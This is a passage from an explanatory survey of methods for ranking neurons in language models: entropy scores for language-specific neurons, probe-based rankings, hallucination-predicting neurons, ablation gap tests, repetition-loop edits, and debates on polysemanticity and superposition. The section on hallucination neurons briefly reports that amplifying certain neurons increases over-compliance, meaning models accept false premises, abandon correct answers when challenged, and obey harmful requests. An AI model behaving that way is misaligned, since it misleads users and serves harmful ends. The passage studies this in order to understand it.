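Mean activation did much better than chance, and in Qwen it beat the gain in log-probability. But its success varied widely between the two models, and removing the neurons chosen by entropy made Qwen slightly more accurate. Scores that use the output aren't always better. Without its attention-head step, HONES achieved drops of only 10.2% and 11.0%. The experiment tests each set of neurons as a whole, so it doesn't show how many neurons in the set are false positives.

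### Selectivity and entropy

Selectivity scores compare a neuron's activations on different classes of input. If all sixteen settings of a, b, c and d are equally common, the selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues is 1 for e, 0.44 for a and b, and 0.18 for c and d, so e ranks first even though it has no influence. Some methods that build logical rules from neurons choose the neurons by purity, a similar measure of how well a neuron separates classes.

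With many classes, researchers often use entropy, which measures how evenly something is spread. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, use it to look for neurons that specialise in one or two human languages. Let pₖ be the share of tokens in language k on which a neuron's activation is above zero. Dividing each pₖ by their sum gives p′ₖ, and the score, called LAPE (language activation probability entropy), is

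LAPE = −Σₖ p′ₖ log p′ₖ

With seven languages, a neuron equally active in all of them scores log 7, about 1.95. A neuron active on 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in each other language scores 0.75. A neuron active on 0.6% of French tokens and 0.02% of tokens in each other language also scores 0.75, because the score depends only on the proportions. Tang and colleagues therefore also require a neuron to activate often in at least one language.

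In Llama-2-70B, about 23,000 of the 2.29 million neurons were identified as language-specific, mostly in the first and last layers. Only 836 were specific to English, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other six languages. GPT-4 then rated the model's answers from 1 to 10 after each language's neurons were set to zero. Removing the French neurons lowered the rating for French from 4.19 to 2.50, while removing random neurons left it at 4.22. But removing the French neurons also lowered the rating for Spanish, from 3.51 to 2.29, so their effect was not limited to French.

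### Choosing language neurons by relevance

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, object that being active in a language doesn't make a neuron necessary for it. CRANE uses relevance propagation to score each neuron's contribution to the output on many inputs in each language. It then calculates the kurtosis of those scores:

kurtosis = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

where R is the neuron's relevance on an input, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of R. Kurtosis is high when a neuron's relevance is usually close to its average but occasionally far from it. CRANE selects neurons with high kurtosis in the target language compared with the others.

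Le and Li tested the selected neurons by setting them to zero in Llama-2-7B. They used a different multiple-choice test for each language and removed equal numbers of random neurons for comparison.

| Neurons removed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| English, by LAPE | 45.8% | 33.5% | 37.1% |
| English, by CRANE | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| Random, same number as English | 42.5% | 31.8% | 36.8% |
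| Chinese, by LAPE | 45.9% | 34.1% | 37.8% |
| Chinese, by CRANE | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Random, same number as Chinese | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |
| Vietnamese, by LAPE | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| Vietnamese, by CRANE | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random, same number as Vietnamese | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |

Removing CRANE's English and Vietnamese neurons did far more damage than removing LAPE's, but only the Vietnamese set was clearly specific to its language. Removing the English set lowered accuracy in both English and Vietnamese by about 24% of its original value. Removing the Chinese set reduced accuracy in Chinese less than removing random neurons did, and reduced accuracy in Vietnamese more. The Chinese result is hard to interpret because the intact model scored only 34.7%, and guessing would score 25%.

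The Vietnamese set had a similar effect in the chat version of the model, even though Le and Li did not reselect the neurons for that version. Accuracy fell from 40.7% to 28.7% in Vietnamese and from 47.2% to 44.3% in English.

Tang and colleagues found that removing LAPE's neurons from Llama-2-7B raised perplexity, mainly in the target language. But Le and Li found that removing LAPE's neurons had no consistent effect on either multiple-choice tests or written answers. A model that predicts text less well might still choose the right option in a multiple-choice test, but that would not explain the result for written answers.

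LAPE's weakness may lie partly in how it summarises activations. It counts only whether an activation is above zero, although neurons in most recent models can also have negative activations. If a neuron is usually near −0.2 in English and −0.05 in every other language, LAPE treats it as inactive throughout. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the full distributions of activations, p and q, in each pair of languages:

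overlap = ∫ min(p(v), q(v)) dv

The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they are completely separate. The method selects neurons for which one language, or a small group of languages, overlaps little with the rest.

The paper tested the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by replacing their activations with their averages in the other languages. The damage per neuron to the target language was 4.9 times as large as with LAPE. Replacing LAPE's English neurons did no measurable damage, while replacing the new English set raised the average loss per token by 1.47, which multiplies perplexity by about 4.3. Replacing the Chinese set had almost no effect, because most of the neurons linked to Chinese were shared with other languages. Replacing the neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. A score based only on activations can therefore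 find neurons with large and fairly specific effects.

### Ranking neurons with a probe

A linear probe predicts a property, such as whether a verb is in the past tense, from a weighted sum of activations:

P(property) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

where σ turns any number into a probability. Training sets the weights wᵢ, and sorting the neurons by the absolute value of wᵢ gives a ranking. Antverg and Belinkov trace this method to Dalvi and colleagues, who proposed it in 2019 and supported it with both probing and ablation.

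In the example network, a probe trained to predict the right answer ranks neuron e first. If training penalises the total size of the weights, e gets all the weight, because the other neurons add nothing to what e predicts.

| Score | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on the studied input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean activation over all sixteen settings | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
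| Activation × length of outgoing weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Selectivity for "yes" | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Share of weight in the penalised probe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss in y when removed | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers usually judge a probe-based ranking of neurons by training a probe on the top neurons and measuring its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov object that this mixes up the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe, since a good probe can do well even with badly chosen neurons.

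To separate the two, they compared three rankings. The first used the weights of a linear probe. The second used a probe that assumes activations follow a bell curve, and at each step added the coordinate that most improved that probe. The third used no probe and sorted coordinates by the difference between their average values for, say, past-tense and present-tense words. They tested both probes with each ranking, each ranking reversed, and a random order, in 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

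In about half of the combinations, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own. The bell-curve probe often did better partly by memorising which words had which label. With small sets, the linear probe was more accurate with the bell-curve ranking than with its own. Accuracy alone would therefore be a poor guide to which ranking was better.

Their second objection is that encoding information is not the same as influencing predictions. Testing for influence by ablation was difficult, because they could set 200 to 400 of the 768 coordinates to zero without changing the model's predictions. Instead, they moved each chosen coordinate from its average for one label towards its average for another and well past it, with larger steps for higher-ranked coordinates. They counted a change as successful if the model predicted the same word with a different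 value of the attribute, such as "made" instead of "makes".

The table gives the success rate in the last layer and the number of coordinates changed, both at the point where changing more coordinates brought little further gain.

| Attribute | Linear probe | Bell-curve probe | Difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% with 60 | 41% with 120 | 46% with 30 |
| Spanish number | 23% with 150 | 16% with 140 | 40% with 80 |
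| Spanish gender | 26% with 130 | 16% with 110 | 35% with 60 |

The ranking without a probe usually achieved more with fewer changes, although it was rarely the best at helping probes predict the attribute. The test somewhat favours this ranking, because the size of each change depends on the difference in averages, and the ranking sorts by that same difference. The ranking also caused more unintended errors than the other two.

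### Neurons that predict hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible but false statement. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, used a probe to find neurons that predict this. They asked models trivia questions ten times each and kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured each neuron's contribution while the model was writing the answer itself:

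contributionᵢ = ‖mᵢvᵢ‖ / ‖MLP(x)‖

Each neuron's score is the length of the vector it writes, divided by the length of the whole layer's output vector. A probe with a penalty on its weights then selected fewer than 0.1% of the neurons. In Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, a classifier using these neurons correctly classified 76.9% of answers as true or false, compared with 62.0% for one using random neurons. On biomedical questions, the figures were 71.0% and 56.0%.

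Gao and colleagues tested the neurons' causal effect on what they call over-compliance, but not on the rate of factual errors. Over-compliance included accepting false premises, following misleading text, giving up correct answers when challenged, and obeying harmful requests. They multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3, and over-compliance generally increased with the factor, though not steadily in every model. The results suggest that the neurons influence how readily a model goes along with the user, which is different from causing false answers to ordinary questions.

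Two later studies measured accuracy directly. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) selected neurons separately for six kinds of task, including trivia, law and computer code. Setting these neurons' activations to zero in three models changed the error rate by 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Tripling the activations had no significant effect either.

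In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) set nine selected neurons in Gemma-3-4B to zero. Accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% after zeroing random neurons from the same layers. They take this small but statistically significant drop as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. But removing neurons that cause hallucination should raise accuracy. Accuracy may have fallen because they selected every neuron with a nonzero weight in the probe, including any that predicted correct answers, whereas Gao and colleagues altered only neurons that predicted false answers.

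Neurons that the probe leaves out could also serve as predictors. Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of the 22 neurons selected across three datasets correlated above 0.7 with a neuron that the probe had left out. When neurons are this similar, a penalised probe tends to keep one and drop the others more or less arbitrarily. If the example network had a sixth neuron that always copied e, the probe could keep either one. When Cavus and colleagues switched to a penalty that spreads weight over similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection still ranked near the top.

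How well the detectors work on new questions depends on how much those questions differ from the training questions. Vaddi and Vaddi measured the chance that a detector would score a wrong answer higher than a right one, where guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.783 on the kind of task used for training and 0.563 on other kinds. Cavus and colleagues trained a detector on trivia questions, and it scored 0.868 on biomedical questions, which also ask for short factual answers. Many of Vaddi and Vaddi's tasks were quite unlike trivia, such as judging the tone of financial news, and their study counted any wrong answer as a "hallucination".

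### When these scores are useful

The main arguments for activation scores are that they take little compute and are stable. They need no backward pass, and researchers can reuse one set of recorded activations for many properties. Their rankings change little across samples of text, although in tests by Eswar and colleagues two of the most stable rankings were among the worst at identifying which units a model could lose.

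The saving in computation is often small, since activation times gradient needs only one extra backward pass for each input. But a gradient requires a target, and sometimes there isn't an obvious one. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, studied an audio model trained without labels to fill in missing parts of recordings. They used an entropy score like LAPE to find out which kinds of sound its neurons had learned to distinguish. They found neurons specific to nearly every class in eight datasets, including musical pitches, emotions and languages. Many neurons that responded to female voices in one dataset also did so in another. A similar model trained on labelled sounds had about half as many class-specific neurons.

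These findings describe what the model represents, whether or not each neuron affects a later decision. To test for effects on decisions as well, Kawamura and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's output and set some of the neurons to zero. Removing 22 neurons that responded to both angry and happy speech made the classifier worse at recognising those two emotions. Removing 26 neurons that responded to both classical music and jazz made it better at recognising country and pop.

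## Tests of whether the rankings are right

Any score, even a random number, can put neurons in order. A ranking is right if the network depends more on the neurons near the top than on those near the bottom. One can check this by removing neurons from each end. Removing the lowest-ranked neurons should break little, and removing the same number of the highest-ranked ones should break a lot. The difference is the gap:

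gap = damage from removing the top k% − damage from removing the bottom k%

A good ranking has a large positive gap, and a random one has a gap of zero on average. A negative gap means the neurons at the bottom matter more than those at the top.

The table shows the results of the test for three rankings of the neurons in the example network. All five neurons are on at the start, and the test removes three neurons from each end of each ranking.

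| Ranking (scores for a, b, c, d, e) | Loss in y, bottom three removed | Loss in y, top three removed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation (2, 2, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Shapley value (1, 1, 1.5, 1.5, 0) | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Selectivity for "yes" (0.44, 0.44, 0.18, 0.18, 1) | 5 | 2 | −3 |

Single ablation fails this test even though each of its scores is exactly right. It ranks c and d lowest because each compensates when the other is removed, but the test removes both. To pass, a score has to account for groups of neurons that compensate for each other, as the Shapley value does.

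### Seven scores on five language models

In July 2026, Eswar and colleagues ran this test on seven scores and five language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Three of the scores use only weights or activations, two use a backward pass, one is a random number, and one averages the ranks from the two backward-pass scores. The seven scores do not include activation times gradient.

They call each row of a weight matrix a neuron. A row produces one number in the output of a single matrix multiplication, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,376,256 such rows. An MLP neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, and two thirds of the rows each produce one of these numbers, so zeroing any of those rows turns off a neuron in the usual sense. The remaining rows produce coordinates inside the attention layers or in an MLP layer's output.

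They scored the rows on 128 short passages from Wikipedia, zeroed a share of the rows all at once without retraining, and measured perplexity on other passages. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 with no rows zeroed. The last column gives the rank correlation between the scores from 8 passages and those from all 128.

| Score | Perplexity, bottom 30% removed | Perplexity, top 30% removed | Repeatability |
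|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 762,286 | 645,432 | – |
| Weight size | 1.05 million | 2.03 million | uses no text |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 976,078 | 0.9998 |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 0.994 |
| Relevance propagation | 830 | 8.32 million | 0.913 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.8 | 1.40 million | 0.965 |
| Average rank of the last two | 66.1 | 1.54 million | 0.945 |

The scores differ most in how well they identify rows that can be removed with little harm to the model. Removing the rows picked by integrated gradients gave a perplexity of 97.8, over a thousand times lower than with mean activation. That is still nine times the original perplexity, and average accuracy on eight tasks fell from 67% to 38%. Relevance propagation gave a perplexity of 830 and mean activation 139,874, but neither model still worked, with accuracies of 29% and 30% compared with 32% after random removal.

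Removing fewer neurons is more informative because some of the models still work afterward. With the bottom 10% removed, Llama 3.1 8B kept 58% accuracy under integrated gradients, 33% under relevance propagation and 28% under mean activation. Relevance propagation did better in the other four models, where it beat random removal by a wide margin.

Removing the top 30% of rows destroys the model under every score, including random numbers. The gap is then almost equal to the perplexity after that removal, so relevance propagation has the largest gap even though the rows that integrated gradients ranks lowest are much safer to remove. Removing only the top 5% separates the scores better. It raised perplexity to 715,000 for mean activation, 653,000 for integrated gradients and 38,100 for Wanda, compared with 101 for the random ranking. Mean activation therefore does find rows that matter, but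 it also ranks many others that matter at the bottom of the list.

In Gemma 3 12B, the simpler scores did better than integrated gradients when few neurons were removed. Removing the 10% of neurons ranked lowest by Wanda or mean activation left perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while removing the lowest 10% by integrated gradients tripled it to 57.1. At 15%, integrated gradients did better, with a perplexity of 69, compared with 680 for mean activation and 15,100 for Wanda.

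### Repeatable rankings can be wrong

In this test, the two most repeatable of the five rankings that use text, Wanda and mean activation, were also the two least valid. A ranking is repeatable if it comes out the same on different samples of text. The result also held in Qwen3-8B, and it matters because researchers sometimes trust a ranking for being repeatable.

Repeatability is weak evidence that a ranking is right. Ranking rows by weight size always gives the same result because it ignores the text, yet removing the rows it ranked lowest did the most harm. Wanda depends heavily on the same weights, and more text made its ranking worse. Perplexity after removing its bottom 30% rose from 197,000 with 8 passages to 360,083 with 128. With integrated gradients, the same increase in text lowered perplexity from 123 to 97.8. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rankings from weight and activation scores correlated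 negatively with those from backward-pass scores, with correlations between −0.30 and −0.58.

An unstable ranking isn't a better one, though. Integrated gradients was more repeatable than relevance propagation and also chose safer rows.

### Does mass removal just shock the network?

Zeroing 30% of a model's rows puts it in states that never occurred in training, and the damage might come from this rather than from the loss of important rows. Some earlier tests of scores for inputs addressed the problem by retraining the network after each removal. Eswar and colleagues argue instead that the comparison controls for it. Both removals have the same size and form, so any general effect of zeroing rows should appear in both and cancel out of the gap. They add that random rankings produce gaps near zero or negative, so removal alone doesn't create a positive gap.

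The random gaps are not reassuring in every model. At 30% removal, the gap was about −117,000 in Llama 3.1 8B and −3 billion in Gemma 3 12B, which shows how erratic perplexity becomes once a model has collapsed. Lighter removal better answers the objection that shock alone does the damage. Removing 10% of the rows in Llama 3.1 8B raised perplexity to 40,100 when the rows were chosen at random, but to only 18.3 when they were chosen using integrated gradients. If shock alone did the damage, the model should have collapsed in both cases.

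To separate the choice of rows from the choice of layers, Eswar and colleagues removed as many rows from each layer as under each score, but picked the rows within the layer at random. Perplexity was 1,301 with the layer counts from integrated gradients and 459 with those from relevance propagation. Both are far below the 762,286 for fully random removal, so much of the benefit came from sparing the right layers. Removing the rows selected by integrated gradients gave 97.8, so its ranking within layers also helped. The ranking within layers from relevance propagation apparently did not, since removing the rows it selected gave 830, which is worse than removing random rows from the same layers.

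In a separate experiment on a specific behaviour, edits based on two different scores produced the same behaviour, although the scores' top rows overlapped by only 3% to 6%. Two rankings can therefore both be useful even when they share few top rows.

### Eight scores and the groups they lead to

Shilov and colleagues tested how well scores pick out the few neurons behind one prediction, which is hard to judge from removing hundreds of thousands of rows. They repeated their search for groups of neurons with eight scores, each time on a million prompts. They then compared coverage, the share of about 852,000 test prompts on which at least one group passed their ablation tests.

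| Score used to choose neurons | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient of the top prediction alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of outgoing vector | 2.74% |
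| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

In the table, the "gradient" of a token is the gradient of its log-probability, and a standardised activation is measured relative to the neuron's usual values.

The gradient contributes more than the activation, but the two work best together. Ablating a neuron with a large gradient but an activation near zero changes little, because there is almost nothing to remove. The choice of target matters less. The top prediction may have a slight advantage as the target because the ablation tests also measure changes in the model's own predictions.

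The shuffled groups slightly outperformed all three activation scores. Every neuron in them came from a group that activation times gradient had found, so it had already scored well. Groups drawn at random from the whole model would be easier to beat, so this result doesn't mean that activation is worse than chance.

They also checked activation times gradient against neurons that other researchers had linked to arithmetic. Those researchers had used a quite different method, looking for neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B whose outgoing vectors matched directions the model uses for addition. Of the layer's 14,336 neurons, the 40 ranked highest by activation times gradient included 17 of the 28 linked to ordinary addition and 14 of the 15 linked to adding days of the week.

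### Rankings that change from one example to the next

Averages over many passages can hide large differences between single examples. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured those differences for a fault in Google's Gemma 4 models, which can get stuck repeating themselves when writing long lists. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, got most of the first 47 right, then gave "Volans" for the remaining 41.

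One test compared neuron rankings from six recorded loops in each of two models, E4B and 31B. Each ranking ordered the neurons in one layer by activation times the gradient of the repeated token's log-probability. Rankings from different loops on the same prompt had an average correlation of only 0.056 in E4B and 0.122 in 31B. Their lists of the top 100 neurons overlapped by about 10% in E4B and 21% in 31B.

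The correlations probably understate the agreement, because they include thousands of neurons with scores near zero, whose order is mostly noise. E4B has 10,240 neurons per layer, so chance would give an overlap of 1% at most between the top 100 neurons from two loops. But most of the top 100 from one loop are missing from the top 100 of another. Using the same prompt hardly helped, and in 31B, loops from different prompts had a slightly higher correlation (0.138) than loops from the same prompt.

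Lazaridis and colleagues therefore used the rankings only to suggest candidates. They edited candidate units, had the edited models write complete answers to eight prompts, and kept edits that stopped the loops without much effect on other skills. The final edits varied greatly in size:

- In E2B, they reversed the effect of one neuron and tripled that of another.
- In E4B, they set three of 430,080 neurons to zero.
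- In 31B, they set 1,062 neurons in one layer to zero.
- In 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, they switched off 3 of 3,840 experts.

They then tested the edits on new prompts and new random seeds. Across 384 answers, the number of loops fell from 46 to 12. For comparison, they made five random edits to each model, which changed the same number of units in the same layers in the same way. The table gives the number of loops in 48 answers, with and without letting the model reason before it answers.

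| Model | Reasoning | No edit | Chosen edit | Random edits, average and range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | on | 0 | 1 | 0.6 (0–2) |
| E2B | off | 6 | 0 | 4.0 (3–5) |
| E4B | on | 9 | 2 | 6.4 (4–8) |
| E4B | off | 9 | 0 | 8.2 (7–10) |
| 26B | on | 5 | 2 | 2.4 (1–4) |
| 26B | off | 4 | 4 | 3.2 (2–5) |
| 31B | on | 13 | 3 | 8.4 (5–11) |
| 31B | off | 0 | 0 | 0.2 (0–1) |

The chosen edits beat all five random edits in E4B, in E2B without reasoning and in 31B with reasoning. In 26B, random edits did as well as the chosen ones. E2B with reasoning and 31B without reasoning had no loops to remove. In 31B with reasoning, random edits removed about a third of the loops, so some of the benefit came simply from disturbing that layer.

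All the loops occurred on four prompts that reworded earlier ones, and with so few prompts the reduction in any single model could be due to chance. Edits also looked better on the prompts used to choose them. Reversing a single neuron in E2B stopped all 13 loops on the original prompts but only reduced them from 6 to 4 on the new ones. With reasoning on, the final E2B edit also reduced the number of answers the model finished within the length limit from 44 to 33 out of 48.

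In 31B, zeroing only the neurons that ranked high on two different prompts was not enough to remove all the loops. It left 9 to 11 of the original 13, while zeroing the top neurons from both lists, shared or not, removed all 13. The shared sets had at most 33 neurons, compared with 1,062 in the combined set, so their size may explain part of the difference.

### Rankings averaged over many examples

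Rankings can be far more repeatable when they summarise a whole set of tasks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, score neurons by how consistently they contribute to their own layer's output. For each token, the contribution of neuron i is

eᵢ = mᵢ · (vᵢ · d)

where mᵢvᵢ is the vector that the neuron writes and d is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of the layer's whole output. The contributions of all the neurons add up to the length of that output. A neuron's RACE score is its average contribution minus a margin for uncertainty, which is larger when the contributions vary a lot or there are few of them. If the result is negative, the score is zero.

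One test ranked the neurons of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 378 programming problems and on smaller subsets of them. It then compared the top 1% of MLP neurons in each layer across these rankings.

| Problems in the subset | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the ranking from all 378 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The overlap is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. An overlap of 0.82 means that about 90% of the neurons on each list are also on the other, so 100 problems are enough to recover most of the full ranking.

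This need not conflict with the results for repetition loops, which compare single examples. Suppose that each example's scores consist of a stable part plus independent noise, and that the scores from any two examples have a correlation of r. If we average the scores over two separate sets of n examples, the correlation between the averages is

n·r / [1 + (n − 1)·r]

With r = 0.056 and n = 100, the result is 0.86. Rankings that look almost unrelated when compared in pairs can therefore produce a repeatable average.

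The RACE comparison is also easier to pass. The 100 problems are among the 378, so the two rankings share some data. The comparison covers only the top of each list, and RACE doesn't depend on a target token, whereas each loop has its own repeated phrase.

The ranking also works better with more data. The 378 problems supplied 98,560 token positions. When Wang and colleagues ranked neurons using all of them, removing the top 1% reduced accuracy on the problems from 82% to 3%. Accuracy fell only to 70% when the ranking used just the first token of each answer. The edits also did the most damage to programming relative to other skills when the ranking used all 378 problems, even though smaller subsets gave similar lists of neurons.

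### Influential or specific

Wang and colleagues also tested whether RACE and other scores find neurons specific to programming. They scored neurons on the programming problems, then removed the top five MLP neurons in each of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers, or 180 in all.

| Score | Programming, same problems | Programming, other problems | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 82% | 84% | 94% | 81% |
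| Activation × gradient | 10% | 5% | 2% | 15% |
| Relevance propagation | 75% | 84% | 95% | 82% |
| Mean activation | 82% | 4% | 93% | 81% |
| RACE | 74% | 0% | 93% | 82% |

Activation times gradient does by far the best on the test of removing the top neurons, because the model needs its 180 neurons for everything. Wang and colleagues therefore count this result as a failure. Removing the neurons chosen by RACE or mean activation did much less damage to other skills, but the results are odd. Each removal nearly wiped out performance on one set of programming problems and left most of it intact on the other, which was the set used for scoring. The model may have stopped writing answers in the form one of the tests expected.

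To find more specialised neurons, Wang and colleagues also excluded those that ranked high on ordinary text, then removed the top 1% of the rest. They measured selectivity by dividing the average relative loss on the target tests by the loss on the other tests plus one percentage point. For programming, this ratio was about 14 for RACE, 9 for mean activation, 4 for activation times gradient and 3 for relevance propagation. For mathematics, it was about 6 for RACE, 4 for activation times gradient and 2 for mean activation. Mean activation can therefore be better than gradient-based scores at finding specialised neurons, but not reliably.

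### Where to edit

Knowing which parts of a model matter may not help much in deciding where to change it. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the place where a language model appears to store a fact does not predict where editing the fact works best.

The example network shows how this can happen. With a and b on and c and d off, y is 2 and the answer is no. Removing a or b lowers y to 0, while removing c or d changes nothing, so ablation identifies a and b as the influential neurons. But changing the answer to yes requires turning on c or d. Ablation misses them because it measures only what a neuron contributes at its current activation, and the edit depends on what the neuron could contribute at a different one.

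Lazaridis and colleagues report a similar mismatch in E2B. When they removed one layer at a time and measured the probability of the next repeated token, layers 13 to 15 had the strongest effect. But the edits that worked best were in layers 10 and 12, and they found these only by letting edited models write complete answers. They suggest that the model selects the repeated word in the later layers, and that an edit has to act early enough to keep the model from entering the loop.

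In E4B and 31B, the layer with the strongest effect in the first recorded loop was also the layer where editing succeeded. But repeating the measurement on six loops in each model gave a different strongest layer every time.

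## Whether single neurons are the right units to rank

Every ranking of neurons assumes that a neuron is a meaningful unit. Each neuron in the example network has one job by design, but many researchers doubt that real networks are like this. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The argument is that single neurons respond to unrelated inputs because a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so researchers should extract the concepts first and rank those. Each step of this argument met objections in 2026.

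### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Early attempts to interpret neurons in language models went badly. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in a GPT-2 model, but according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, only 5,203 of them (under 2%) captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activation.

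A polysemantic neuron can still have a correct influence score. If removing it lowers the "cat" score by 2 on one photograph, that is its effect on that photograph, whatever else it responds to. But an average over many photographs combines its effect on recognizing cats with its effect on recognizing cars, so its rank no longer has a single meaning.

Cammarata made the main objection to this step in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026. Neurons in recent language models can have positive or negative activations, and a neuron writes opposite vectors for the two signs. Cammarata therefore treats each sign as a separate unit, called a pole. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs,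 and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

He attributes most of the remaining mess to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's function broadens during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Weak tools can also make a neuron look messier than it is. A neuron that responds to the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions, but in many of those cases it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

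Cammarata stresses that the 90% figure is rough. It depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on whether, for example, similar idioms in two languages count as one job or two. Counting poles also makes a network look cleaner than counting neurons would, because a neuron that handles one topic when positive and an unrelated topic when negative counts as two clean poles. If 10% of poles lack a single main job, between 10% and 20% of neurons have at least one such pole. A ranking averaged over many inputs could deal with this by giving each neuron two entries, one for each sign.

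A neuron can also look polysemantic because researchers describe it by its inputs. Suppose c detects cats and d detects cars in the example network. The second-layer neuron ReLU(1 − c − d) then has a single function, which is to signal that neither is present, but it looks arbitrary if researchers describe it as turning off for cats and for cars.

Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), based on work in an Anthropic research programme, describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" in prompts with little in common. Some of the prompts are about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and others are about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention John.

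In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the model, which makes a list that mixes neurons from different layers easier to read.

The 1% applies to single cases, so a neuron could still add one concept in some contexts and a different one in others. The figure also depends on the J-lens, a tool that translates a vector in the middle of a model into words by averaging gradients over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt this average, so some of the readings may be wrong.

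### More concepts than neurons

Superposition is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, which is a pattern of activation across several neurons.

For example, two numbers can store five features as five arrows of length 1, spaced 72° apart around a circle. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the two numbers with that feature's arrow. If only one feature is on, its reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. A threshold slightly above 0.31 then picks out the right feature. But if two features that aren't neighbours are on together, each has a reading of only 0.19, while the absent feature between them has a reading of 0.62. The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together.

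Larger networks have room for far more features. In a space of d dimensions, at most d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with d. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a very small network that Anthropic trained to store 400 features with 30 neurons.

Superposition would be a serious problem for a neuron ranking. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the target through 100 neurons that contribute equally. Removing any one of them lowers the target by 0.01, so a neuron that has a minor effect of 0.05 on its own ranks above all 100.

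Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a network that multiplies x and y by subtracting (x − y)²/4 from (x + y)²/4. The neurons that compute these two terms respond when either x or y is large, so they look polysemantic, but the network has only two quantities to store and enough neurons for both. According to the post, superposition probably still explains much of the polysemanticity in real models.

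Cammarata disputes the original evidence for superposition, which he helped find. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image network InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later neurons to recover. He now argues that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons to recover the car feature, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

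Cammarata also retrained the network with architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99% or more. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that combined unrelated things. If language models behave the same way, the neurons ranked in a small model will be less specific but still interpretable.

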